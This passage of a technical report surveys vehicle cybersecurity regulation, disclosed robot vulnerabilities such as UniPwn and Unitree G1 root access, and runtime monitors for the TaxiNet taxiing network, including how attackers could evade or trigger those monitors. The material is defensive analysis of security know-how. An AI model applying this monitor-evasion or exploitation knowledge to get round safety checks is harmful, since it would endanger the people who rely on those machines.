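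These flaws could help future attackers who have already broken into a car's systems, though they would not have let Miller and Valasek into the Jeep. They also show a limit of checking makers one at a time, because a maker that implements the standard perfectly also implements its flaws. Regulation 155 is weakest here, because Annex 5 requires a countermeasure for most threats but only recommends considering one for malicious internal messages. A maker that rates this risk high must still treat it, but a maker that trusts its outer defences may rate it lower.

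CAN XL is not yet common in production cars, so there is still time to change the standard. The researchers proposed new rules for it, as well as message authentication and software that detects unusual activity. One manufacturer has released a fix. Hyundai's American technical centre helped pay for the work. Carmakers will have to consider the findings in their risk assessments before they adopt CAN XL.

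### What an audit can establish

An auditor can confirm that a company has staff who read vulnerability reports, a procedure for acting on them, and records showing that the staff followed it. This is good evidence that the company will respond to the next flaw, but poor evidence of how many flaws the car has today, because a well-run company can still build a car with a serious flaw.

Regulators reply that threats change faster than they can rewrite the rules. A fixed set of attacks would soon be out of date, and makers could design cars to pass only those attacks. The Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the automated-driving rules told the UN forum that these rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Regulation 155 requires the authority to test a vehicle in addition to the audit. To prevent makers from choosing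 the most lenient country, each authority must share its methods with the others, which have 14 days to comment before it grants its first approval. The Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022) sets out the Italian authority's methods.

The reply is convincing about fixed tests but less so about who decides which risks to test. The authority concentrates on the risks that the maker rated high, so both are likely to miss a risk that the maker underestimated. Suppose a maker rates 180 risks low and is badly wrong about five. If the authority tests ten of the 180 at random, it has about a 25% chance of including at least one of the five. If it tests 30, the chance is about 60%. The regulation already permits such sampling, since it tells authorities to focus on high risks but does not limit them to those.

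Outsiders cannot tell whether any authority does so. The yearly reports go to the authority, and the regulation does not require anyone to publish them or the test results, so buyers learn only that the car passed.

In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed extending the same approach to AI. Makers would set up an audited AI management system covering training data, testing and changes, and would then not need a new approval for each model update. This would save a lot of work, especially for makers that retrain often, but auditing the company would not show whether retraining had made a model easier to fool. The proposal would be much safer if makers had to repeat their search for hostile inputs after every retraining and the authority repeated part of that search on the new model.

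## Unitree robots and the public record of robot vulnerabilities

Unlike carmakers in Europe, makers of robot dogs and humanoids mostly sell without an outside security check, so the public learns about weaknesses from researchers who buy a robot and attack it. Many of them choose robots made by Unitree, of Hangzhou, China. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security firm Alias Robotics, says in an IEEE Spectrum article that they do so because Unitree's robots are available and affordable. A long list of Unitree flaws is therefore not evidence that its rivals' robots are safer.

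### UniPwn and a maker that stopped replying

UniPwn, a 2025 flaw, affected Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. It was in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to put a new robot on their Wi-Fi. The robots used built-in encryption keys that had become public, and their software could run data as commands, a weakness called command injection. Anyone within Bluetooth range could gain root access, which is complete control of the robot's software. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who found the flaw, warned that an infected robot could infect others nearby. An intruder could also block later software updates, including the fix.

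Alias Robotics tested the G1 separately and got the same result, according to Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China*. The flaw is therefore not in doubt, but the repair is harder to judge.

Makris and Finisterre had tried coordinated disclosure, in which researchers report a flaw privately and give the maker time to fix it before they publish. They wrote to Unitree in May 2025. Unitree stopped answering in July, and they published on 20 September. Nine days later, Unitree announced that it had completed "the majority of the fixes" and would send them out soon. The announcement, as IEEE Spectrum quotes it, did not identify any flaw, model or software version, so owners could not use it to check their own robots.

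No outside test of those fixes seems to be public. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) reports that the following spring Benn Jordan, who investigates consumer technology, found an easily exploited command-injection flaw in a Unitree robot dog. The article does not give the model or software version. The fixes may have failed or may never have reached that robot.

### The update that stopped only the demonstration

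In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, Olivier Laflamme (2026) describes two flaws that he and a colleague, Ruikai, found in the Go2. They found the first in October 2025, two days after the robot arrived. An attacker with access to the robot's network could run programs on the robot as root, because it did not check who had sent them.

Unitree answered the researchers' report within a day and asked them to try the attack on a newer version of the software. The attack failed because the newer version no longer exposed the messages the attack relied on. But the vulnerable code was still there, and the researchers reached it the same day using altered data in the robot's phone app. A regression test that only replayed the first attack would have passed the newer version.

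Unitree reproduced both attacks in November and opened an official programme for security reports. Laflamme calls its staff prompt and respectful but thinks the company needs more of them. In one serious lapse, a technical report that the researchers had shared only with Unitree reached someone at a Chinese security laboratory, who posted it on X more than three months before the main patch.

On 30 December, Unitree told the researchers that it had released a fix for one of the flaws, but they did not retest it. Version 1.1.13, released on 24 February 2026, included more patches. Laflamme's article came out the same week, which left owners only a few days to install them. Laflamme expects the first flaw to remain in the EDU version of the Go2, presumably because its buyers need to run their own programs.

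Researchers have kept finding flaws in the Go2. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) lists another command-injection flaw, published in October 2026 and rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity. It affects versions 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4. If that range is right, the flaw mainly endangers owners who have not installed the February update.

### A humanoid taken over from Bluetooth range

Laflamme then spent about three months on the G1 EDU, a version of Unitree's humanoid, and on 27 August 2026 published two separate ways to gain root access to it. One starts from the robot's own network and exploits a service that saves files without properly checking where they go. The other works from Bluetooth range without pairing. It combined a memory error in the robot with a flaw in Unitree's cloud, which would release a robot's secret key to any logged-in user without checking that the user owned the robot. Pudu's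 servers had lacked a similar check.

*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme's list of what an intruder could do to the G1, a robot that weighs about 41 kg. The list includes spying through its cameras and disabling its collision detection. A hijacked G1 could also attack another G1, though Laflamme tried this with only two robots in one room.

Disclosure went well this time. Unitree added the ownership check to its cloud between July and early August and paid Laflamme $5,000 for the two attacks. The check stopped the Bluetooth attack in the form he had demonstrated. However, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) notes that the same route could still be used by someone who had an account linked to the target robot or already had its key. A key stolen before July could therefore have remained useful.

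When Laflamme published, no software version was confirmed to fix the robot itself. Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 five days later. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), this version reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked whether it does.

### No reported fix for a military robot, a cloud fix for vacuums

Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a rugged four-legged robot made by Ghost Robotics. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, coordinated the disclosure of three flaws in the robot and describes them in *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026). An attacker needs access to the robot's local network to exploit any of them.

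- Missing authentication lets an intruder watch the cameras, steer the robot and trigger its emergency stop.
- Poor control of sessions lets an intruder join the operator's session unnoticed.
- Unprotected communications let an intruder disconnect the operator and prevent the operator from regaining control.

The third flaw is particularly serious for a robot that relies on a human on the loop, because that person can no longer intervene. INCIBE wrote in its advisory of 27 July that no solution had been reported, and it had not changed the advisory by early December. Ghost Robotics may have repaired the robots privately for military customers, but other owners cannot base their plans on an unannounced repair.

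Shark's robot vacuums had a weakness in the cloud. Each vacuum identifies itself with a digital certificate, and a researcher known as tokay0 found that he could use one vacuum's certificate to command others in the same cloud region. He tested this on two vacuums he had bought and, depending on the model, could reach the second one's live camera, map of the home and Wi-Fi password.

In 24 hours he saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers in one region, and about 674,000 of them returned the kind of reply linked to the command feature. That figure is an estimate of how many machines the flaw might have reached. He did not attack them, and there is no public evidence that criminals did.

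SharkNinja, the maker, repaired its cloud by 20 July 2026, and owners did not have to install anything. Such a repair protects every connected machine at once, including those whose owners never update them. But one mistaken change to the cloud can undo it, and the mistake would not show in the vacuum's version number. Testers can guard against this by keeping two machines under different accounts and checking after every cloud change that neither can command the other.

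| Case | Access needed | What the attacker gained | Who vouches for the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Unitree models, September 2025 | Bluetooth range | Full control | Unitree |
| Unitree Go2, February 2026 | The robot's network, or altered app data | The ability to run programs on the robot | Unitree |
| Unitree G1 EDU, August 2026 | Bluetooth range, or the robot's network | Full control | Unitree; Laflamme confirms only that the cloud check stops his demonstration |
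| Ghost Robotics Vision 60, July 2026 | The robot's local network | Cameras, movement and emergency stop | Nobody; no repair reported |
| Shark vacuums, fixed July 2026 | A certificate from one vacuum | Control of other vacuums | SharkNinja; the researcher also lists it as patched |

### From a report to a checked repair

For ordinary software, vulnerability monitoring is a well-established chain of steps. Robots can drop out at any of them.

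1. A researcher reports the flaw and the maker reproduces it. UniPwn stalled here because Unitree stopped replying.
2. An authorised organisation issues a CVE number. Laflamme tried one such organisation in January 2026 without success. He got his numbers from another, VulnCheck, on 20 February, 114 days after he first wrote to Unitree. VicOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* offers researchers a specialist route, covering robots' software, firmware and hardware as well as the simulators used to develop them.
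3. Somebody scores the flaw's severity from 0 to 10, which helps owners decide what to repair first.
4. Makers and owners compare the record with a software bill of materials to find every affected product. The record in NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) attributes one UniPwn flaw to firmware shared by all four models. For the G1 flaws of August 2026, nobody had confirmed whether other Unitree robots were affected, and an owner without a component list could not find out.
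5. The maker releases a patch and owners install it. Posch mentions a general distrust of Unitree's updates, which may lead some owners to refuse the repair.
6. Somebody other than the maker attacks the patched robot, using variations on the original attack as well as the original.

The last step is most clearly missing from Unitree's record. Researchers have little reason to return to a flaw they have already published, and the work is expensive. Laflamme's $5,000 was about a quarter of the price of a G1. A maker could hold back part of each reward and pay it for a retest of the patched version. In October 2025, a new route to the old code on the Go2 took less than a day to find, which suggests that such retests would be worth paying for.

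### What a severity score leaves out

Most severity scores follow the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* gives the G1's Bluetooth flaw a score of 7.7, based on these ratings.

| Factor | Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's position | Adjacent | Near the robot or on its network |
| Difficulty | High | The attacker must defeat a built-in protection |
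| Account or owner's help | None | The attacker needs neither |
| Effect on the robot | High | Its data, software and availability are all exposed |
| Effect on other systems | None | The damage stops at the robot |

The last rating looks odd for an attack that can spread from robot to robot. The scorers may have treated each infection as a separate attack, which is a defensible reading of the rules, but a rating made that way would understate the risk to someone who keeps 30 robots in one warehouse.

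The Vision 60's session flaw has the same ratings as the G1 flaw, so it also scores 7.7. Yet INCIBE describes it as allowing only partial interference with the robot, while the G1 flaw lets an intruder switch off collision detection. The current version of CVSS has an optional field for injury to people, but the published ratings for both robots leave it out. Owners therefore have to consider for themselves how heavy the robot is, how fast it moves and who works beside it.

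Severity scores can also mislead when an attack combines several flaws. BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots* lists four CVE numbers for UniPwn, with scores from 4.7 to 8.2. A team that repairs flaws in order of score would fix the one rated 4.7 last, even if fixing it were the easiest way to stop the attack.

### The first figures from a robot vulnerability database

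On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to DEF CON, launched an open database with help from VicOne. It lists publicly known flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November.

Of 1,134 assessed records, 897 (79.1%) are for flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network or from nearby. Only eight require touching the hardware. The other 229 presumably fall into the remaining CVSS category, local access, in which the attacker already has some access to the machine or tricks a user into opening a file. If so, more than 99% of the flaws require no physical contact, though 79.1% is a better guide to the share a stranger could exploit.

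Only 255 of the records concern robots specifically. The group found that:

- an attacker could exploit 167 of them (65.5%) over a network with no login and no action by the user;
- 127 (49.8%) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software;
- 81 (31.8%) could have serious effects on physical safety, in the group's own judgement.

The second figure is the most useful, but it does not mean that half of the known robot flaws are still open, because a maker may repair a flaw without telling anyone. Much AI software is open source, so outsiders can see each repair in the code, while most robot makers keep their code private. Part of the gap between 49.8% and 90% may therefore exist because robot repairs are harder to see. Still, a repair is of little use to a robot's owner if nobody can confirm it.

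The database also cannot show what share of robots is vulnerable. It counts flaws that somebody looked for, found and published, so it over-represents cheap robots and weaknesses that researchers can test without expensive equipment. A maker with no recorded flaws may have excellent security, or its robots may cost too much for researchers to buy. VicOne sells security products and so benefits from attention to the problem, but the database is open, so others can check the counts.

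### What EU law asks of robot makers

Two EU laws make parts of this chain legally required. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most products whose software can connect to a device or network. It excludes medical devices, type-approved cars and products made only for defence or national security. The defence exemption might cover a Vision 60 built for an army, but probably not one built for a private security firm.

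Its reporting duty began on 11 September 2026 and covers products already on sale. A maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Similar deadlines apply to severe security incidents, but the final report is due within a month.

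This reporting duty starts only when somebody exploits a flaw. INCIBE lists no exploitation of the Vision 60's flaws, and OffSeq knew of none for the Go2 flaw published in October. The duty alone would not require either maker to tell the authorities about an unexploited flaw, however easy it was to exploit.

The Act's wider duties are due to apply from 11 December 2027, under the timetable adopted in 2024. Makers must then not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must also keep a software bill of materials, provide an address for reporting vulnerabilities, publish a policy on coordinated disclosure and repair flaws without delay. They must provide security updates for a support period of at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time.

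A maker in Unitree's position in July 2025 would then break the law by ignoring a valid report. However, makers do not have to publish the component list, and they can assess their own compliance for most products. The Act requires regular security tests but does not generally require an outsider to repeat an attack on the patched product, so the sixth step of the chain remains voluntary.

The Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from 20 January 2027, treats cybersecurity as a matter of physical safety. It requires protection against "corruption", which means accidental or deliberate alteration of the software, data or signals that keep a machine safe. Connecting another device must not create a hazard. The machine must be able to show which safety software is installed and keep evidence of any interference with it. Its control system must also withstand reasonably foreseeable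 malicious attempts to create a hazard. Disabling a humanoid's collision detection is a foreseeable attack because researchers have already published a way to do it.

The regulation also covers "self-evolving behaviour", such as when a machine keeps learning in use. The maker's risk assessment must include any behaviour this learning may produce. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, record data about its safety-related decisions, and allow people to correct it at any time. If a safety component uses machine learning and has self-evolving behaviour, an independent body must take part in the assessment.

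These rules limit what a machine may learn. A warehouse robot could keep learning to pack boxes faster, as long as it never reached beyond its marked area. If separate, unchanging software enforces that boundary, as the geofence did on the rebuilt helicopter, a test of the boundary can remain valid while the learned behaviour changes. But if the learned model determines where the boundary lies, the test is out of date as soon as the model learns something new. Makers may also argue about whether a model that learned in the factory and no longer changes counts as self-evolving.

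### When software searches for the flaws

The researchers in these cases were specialists, and some makers may have relied on such people being rare. In March 2026, Alias Robotics published *Cybersecurity AI: Hacking Consumer Robots in the AI Era*, a study in which an AI agent attacked consumer robots. IOActive (2026), whose researcher contributed to the study, says the agent received only each product's name and access to the product, with no documentation or earlier research. The study does not measure how far a beginner would get, because the agent's developers build knowledge of robots into it and know how to run it. It therefore does not fully support IOActive's conclusion that the barrier of specialised knowledge "no longer exists".

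DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that automatically find and repair software flaws, offers better controlled conditions, though its targets were ordinary open-source programs. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues) describes the August 2025 final, in which seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language-model credit. The scored projects contained 63 known flaws, most of them written for the contest so that the language models could not have seen them in training.

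Two features of the contest would suit robot testing. In 32 of the 48 scored projects, the systems had to examine a recent change to the code, the task a robot maker faces before every update. The organisers also tested each team's patches against the attack inputs found by all the teams, so a patch that blocked only one input could fail. They awarded more points for repairing a flaw than for finding it.

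The contest results are less relevant to the other weaknesses in this section. To prove a flaw, a system had to produce an input that made a program crash or otherwise run abnormally, but a cloud service that releases a robot's key to the wrong user is still running normally. The organisers also left five projects unscored for lack of suitable test programs. One was FreeRTOS, a small operating system common in embedded devices.

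Newer AI models are starting to find flaws that cause no crash. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Anthropic's Claude models, given a codebase and no hints, found 11 of 21 known bugs. Some of those bugs may have been in the models' training data, so their success rate on new code could be lower. The models also found new flaws, including one in the design of an open-source security chip.

Faster discovery reduces the value of an old clean test report, even if the robot has not changed. Suppose there is an even chance that a robot has one serious flaw, and a test would find it one time in five. After a clean result, the chance that the flaw exists is

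(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44%.

An attacker whose search is no better than the test then has about a 9% chance of finding a flaw (0.44 × 0.2). If a new tool raises the attacker's success rate to 11 in 21, that chance rises to 23%.

If the maker runs the new tool first and finds nothing, the attacker's chance of finding a flaw falls to about 14%, and probably lower, since two copies of the same tool tend to miss the same flaws. The calculation assumes the searches are independent and uses invented starting odds, but it shows why a clean report should give its date, the software version and the tools used. A maker that repeats the search only when it changes its own code doesn't account for improvements in other people's tools.

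Finding more flaws also creates more repair work. A security team that can fix ten flaws a month can keep up with eight reports a month. If AI tools double the reports to 16, the backlog grows by six a month and reaches 72 after a year. Some of the people who found those flaws will publish them whether or not the maker is ready.

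## A taxiing aircraft that monitors its own neural network

A machine can also collect evidence about its own safety while it operates, which matters because test results go out of date. Researchers in DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, which dealt with machines with learned components, tried this on TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera and a neural network to steer an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. They focused mostly on accidents, so it is less clear how well the approach would work against an attacker.

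### From camera image to steering command

A camera on the wing photographs the runway ahead. The network uses each image to estimate the cross-track error, d (the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline), and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft and the runway). A conventional controller turns these estimates into a steering command. The camera then takes the next image from the aircraft's new position, so one bad estimate can lead to another.

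In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues searched for conditions that made TaxiNet fail. In a flight simulator, they varied the time of day, clouds, rain and the aircraft's starting position and angle. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline and had ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres, where it had to stay for the rest of a 30-second run. It did this in 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

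TaxiNet did badly in dim early-morning light, and the aircraft veered off where a second runway crossed the first and interrupted the markings. On clear afternoons, the aircraft's own shadow caused errors in the network's estimates. The team confirmed this by switching off shadows in the simulator, after which the erratic afternoon results disappeared. When they repeated the failed runs using the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimates, the controller always succeeded, so the network's errors had caused the failures.

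Retraining on a wider range of images raised the success rate to 82% and cut runway departures to 3.9%. A training set that covered the conditions more evenly gave a success rate of 83% and runway departures of 0.6%, but the network trained on it still failed at the crossing.

### A simple controller behind the complicated one

Runtime assurance limits the consequences of the errors a network will sometimes make. The usual design is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its parts as a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which of the two to use. Engineers verify the monitor and the safe controller but not the network.

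*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) defines the switching rule with three sets of states. The paper is about mobile networks, but the rule applies equally to aircraft.

- S is the safe set, for instance every position on the taxiway.
- R is the recoverable set, the states from which the safe controller can bring the system back without leaving S.
- T is the trigger set, the states in which the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge.

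The sets must satisfy T ⊆ R ⊆ S. If x is the current state, π_p the learned controller and π_s the safe one, the command is

u = π_p(x) if x ∈ T, and u = π_s(x) if x ∉ T.

Al-Eryani warns that engineers often confuse R with S. An aircraft half a metre from the edge and rolling towards it is still in S, but braking may no longer stop it in time.

Suppose the aircraft may go up to 8 metres from the centreline and is drifting away from it at 0.5 metres per second (the speeds and times are invented). The monitor and brakes take one second to respond, during which the aircraft drifts 0.5 metres. It drifts another metre in the four seconds it then takes to stop. If the position estimate can be wrong by 1.5 metres, the monitor has to act when the estimate reaches 8 − 0.5 − 1 − 1.5 = 5 metres. If a wet surface doubles the stopping time, the monitor has to act at 4 metres.

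*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes how Collins Aerospace applied the idea to TaxiNet. The safe response controlled the aircraft's speed rather than taking over its steering. A contingency manager, which relied on several monitors, commanded the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt, depending on its current position and where it was likely to stop. Slowing down gave the network time to improve its estimate, which avoided some unnecessary stops.

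| Monitor | How it works | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up measured velocity to estimate d | By preference |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection | If GPS is unavailable or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up measured acceleration to estimate d | If neither of the others is available |
| Network confidence | Checks whether images resemble the training data | To decide whether the aircraft can resume after slowing or halting |

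The engineers used formal specifications to generate the contingency manager and the software that selects a monitor, both with proofs of correctness. For the demonstration, they trained a network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe, as they did at noon with a network trained only on afternoon images. These runs show that the design can work, but not how often it would miss a danger or stop the aircraft needlessly.

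In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) evaluated a different check, which looks inside the network for patterns of activity associated with large errors. Of 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed. The network classified heading correctly, using three categories, for 70% of all images and 76% of those that passed. For sideways position, with five categories, accuracy rose from 62% to 66%. The check helped, but the network still misclassified many of the images that passed.

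When an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it stops the aircraft after a set number of failures in a row. If failures were independent, three in a row would occur 0.6% of the time (0.179³). But a shadow that spoils one image will probably spoil the next, so needless stops would be more common.

### An assurance case that changes on the runway

A conventional assurance case records what engineers believed when they approved the system. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, developed a way to recalculate part of the case while the aircraft taxis. They left the written argument fixed during a run because it is meant to convince people, who can revise it between missions. Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, also separate updates made during a run from those made between missions.

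| Part of the assurance case | When it changes |
|---|---|
| The argument, the list of hazards and the safety requirements | Before use, or when people revise them between missions |
| Confidence that the aircraft is close enough to the centreline | Continually during a mission |
| Estimated failure rates of safety measures | Between missions, using recorded data |

Asaadi and colleagues recalculated the confidence in the claim that the aircraft was less than 2 metres from the centreline (|d| < 2 m). They used a dynamic Bayesian network, a probabilistic model of how a situation changes over time. It divides the runway into nine strips and estimates the probability that the aircraft is in each, based on the camera image, the neural network's estimates and the probabilities a moment earlier. If an outlier detector flags the image as unusual, the model gives it less weight. The confidence is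 the total probability of the seven strips within 2 metres of the centreline. The model also forecasts this confidence about two seconds ahead.

If the probability of being outside the 2-metre limit reaches 30%, the claim no longer holds. The software then decides whether to continue, slow down or stop, based on the aircraft's state and the risk of leaving the runway. The team and its industrial partners chose 30% to balance safety against stopping too often.

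A simpler model with invented numbers shows the effect of false alarms. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the aircraft is outside the limit, and a monitor raises an alarm for 90% of images taken outside it and 5% of images taken inside. After one alarm, Bayes' rule gives

P(outside | alarm) = (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 27%.

This is just below the threshold, so the aircraft continues. A second, independent alarm raises the probability to 87%.

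| False alarms when inside the limit | Probability of being outside after one alarm | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of images | 65% | 99% |
| 5% of images | 27% | 87% |
| 20% of images | 8% | 29% |

With a 20% false-alarm rate, even two alarms are not quite enough to stop the aircraft. The probabilities in the table also hold only if false alarms are independent. If one shadow causes several in a row, the software will greatly overestimate the probability that something is wrong.

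Asaadi and colleagues compared their model with the neural network's own estimates in simulated conditions that neither had seen.

| Network's training images | Test conditions | Violations detected, network / model | False alarms, network / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoons | Clear, 07:30 | 95% / 100% | 15% / 0% |
| Afternoons | Clear, 10:15 | 87% / 100% | 17% / 0% |
| Afternoons | Overcast, 07:30 | 85% / 100% | 13% / 0% |
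| Clear weather | Overcast, 12:15 | 1% / 99% | 0% / 20% |
| Clear weather | Clear, 11:45 | 20% / 80% | 0% / 2% |

The most striking result came from the overcast noon test, in which the network missed 99% of the cases where the aircraft was outside the limit and the model caught nearly all of them. But the model also raised a false alarm in a fifth of the cases where the aircraft was within the limit. The model interprets images with a second learned component, trained on about 37,000 images from the same simulator, so its performance on a real runway may differ.

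*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) gives an example of an update between missions. A safety measure that switches off the neural network when necessary has worked in 24 of 32 tests, or 75%. In service it then fails four times out of ten. Its estimated success rate falls to (24 + 6) / (32 + 10) ≈ 71%, and the estimated chance of leaving the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. If the operators also delay emergency braking, the chance reaches 24 in 100,000 and exceeds the approved limit, even if no aircraft has yet left the runway.

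A long record makes such an estimate slow to change. If the measure had worked in 2,400 of 3,200 tests, the same four failures would lower the estimate only from 75% to 74.95%. This slowness is reasonable when failures are random, but it could hide the start of an attack. Denney and Pai were concerned with operators who gradually relax precautions, not people who deliberately undermine them.

### An attacker who knows about the monitor

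None of these TaxiNet experiments included an attacker. Unlike shadows or dim light, an attacker can adapt to a monitor by looking for an image that passes its checks and still misleads the network. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), on a similar taxiing network, notes that small changes to an image's pixels can greatly change such a network's output.

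Evasion also makes the calculated confidence wrong. In the example with a 5% false-alarm rate, an image that causes no alarm raises confidence that the aircraft is inside the limit from 98% to 99.8%. That figure assumes the monitor misses only 10% of violations, a rate that engineers would have measured on natural faults. If an attacker can suppress alarms, the absence of an alarm is no longer evidence of safety, but the calculated confidence would still rise with every image as the aircraft rolled towards the grass.

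*ConfGuard* (2026) reports a test against attackers who adapt to the monitor, though in industrial maintenance rather than on a vehicle. The attacker altered sensor data from 100 test engines to make healthy engines appear to need maintenance. The monitor checked whether each new prediction of an engine's remaining life was a plausible step from earlier ones. When the attacker made no effort to stay hidden, the monitor detected the attack on every engine before it did any harm. It never caught an attacker who kept every change within the permitted step in time, and that attacker caused false alarms in 63.8% of the periods when the engine was healthy.

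A simpler monitor that checked only whether predictions stayed within a fixed range allowed false alarms in all those periods. The better monitor therefore slowed the hidden attacker but did not stop it. The experiment gave this attacker unrealistically precise control, so 63.8% is an upper bound. The attack resembles the gradual satellite spoofing of self-driving cars, where each false position was also close enough to the last to pass the test.

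### Sensors beyond the attacker's reach

Independent sensors are the obvious defence against evasion, and Al-Eryani's paper proves how much independence a monitor needs. To withstand an attacker who controls q measurement channels, the monitor must still be able to tell whether the system is safe after losing any 2q of its channels. If three sensors each measure d directly and report 1, 1 and 6 metres, and at most one is false, d must be 1 metre. With only two sensors, reporting 1 and 6 metres, no calculation can reveal which is false. Tolerating two false readings takes five such sensors.

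Collins's GPS, vision and inertial monitors are not independent, because the system resets the GPS position using the vision estimate and starts the inertial estimate from one of the other two. A deceived camera could therefore corrupt all three. The system also chooses the monitor with the highest confidence instead of taking a vote, so it might follow a convincing false GPS signal. The design is sensible for its purpose of handling accidental sensor failures, but it would need changes to withstand deception.

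*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) recommends checking whether the learned controller, monitor and fallback share power, processors, memory or communications, because a fault in a shared part could disable all three.

Sensors that an attacker cannot influence help the monitor a great deal. In one of Al-Eryani's simulated networks, three trusted counters raised the number of corrupted channels the monitor could tolerate from two to six. But authenticating a sensor does not prevent deception, because an authenticated camera will still accurately record a false centreline.

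### Hand-overs on demand

An attacker may also want the monitor to intervene. Al-Eryani compared five monitors under one attack on a simulated network whose load had to stay below 1. The attacker controlled more channels than the monitors could tolerate, so the readings were consistent with both safe and unsafe states.

| How the monitor handles ambiguous readings | Highest load | Hands over control |
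|---|---|---|
| Accepts a possible state of the attacker's choice | 52.9 | Never |
| Finds the state that best fits all the readings | 0.77 | Step 14 |
| Assumes the worst possible state | 0.58 | Step 13 |
| Assumes the worst, but ignores the age of the readings | 18.5 | Step 18, too late |
| Hands over as soon as readings are ambiguous | 0.23 | Step 5 |

By assuming the worst possible state, the monitor kept the network safe without handing over control as soon as there was any doubt. But the attacker could force a hand-over at any time by pushing the system towards the edge of the trigger set, and no monitor using those channels could prevent it.

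A forced hand-over on a runway could leave the aircraft stopped in the way of others. If the aircraft resumes automatically, the attacker can stop it again, but requiring a person to inspect it first means that a single false alarm causes a longer delay.

### Protecting the monitor and its log

Attackers can also target the monitor's software, because whoever controls it can leave a misled network in charge. Bulusu's survey, *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), describes a Simplex design called BlueBox, which runs a verified safety controller on separate hardware and blocks dangerous commands from the main controller. Another system, YOLO, restarts controllers as often as every 100 milliseconds to remove malware, but this does not repair the flaw that let the malware in, so the attacker may be able to return.

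Remote attestation lets a ground station check what software the monitor is running.

1. The ground station sends the aircraft a new random number.
2. A protected chip on the aircraft signs that number together with a cryptographic fingerprint of the monitor's software, using a key that never leaves the chip.
3. The ground station verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved version.

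The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old answer. Attestation shows which software the chip measured, but the approved version may contain a flaw, and malware that alters the memory after the measurement may go undetected. Attestation also cannot detect misleading camera input.

The log needs protection because the updates between missions depend on it. If an attacker deleted the four failures in Denney and Pai's example, the estimated reliability would rise to 30/38, or 79%, when it should fall to 71%. To make such changes detectable, the aircraft can calculate a fingerprint for each log entry that also covers the previous fingerprint:

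hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ).

If the aircraft regularly sends the latest fingerprint of its log to the ground, nobody can later change or delete an earlier entry without causing a mismatch. A compromised monitor could still write false entries. *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* (Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, 2024) proposes connecting the assurance case to the ground control system. That system would be a natural place to keep the fingerprints.

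### Updating a security claim

Research on updating security claims during operation is at an early stage. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes a framework for assurance during design, operation and later changes. It cites MAPE-SAC, a 2019 framework for managing security assurance cases dynamically. Nobody appears to have published a trial in which a vehicle re-evaluated its security case during an attack.

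A security claim is harder to measure than a distance from the centreline, because no sensor can confirm that the monitor is free of attackers. Operational data can more easily show that the claim is false, for example when attestation finds an unknown program. A useful security case could therefore recheck the conditions it depends on, such as whether the software is approved, whether independent sensors agree and whether new flaws have been reported in the components. Even if all of these checks passed, they would not justify a figure such as 99.8%.

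### If the network keeps learning

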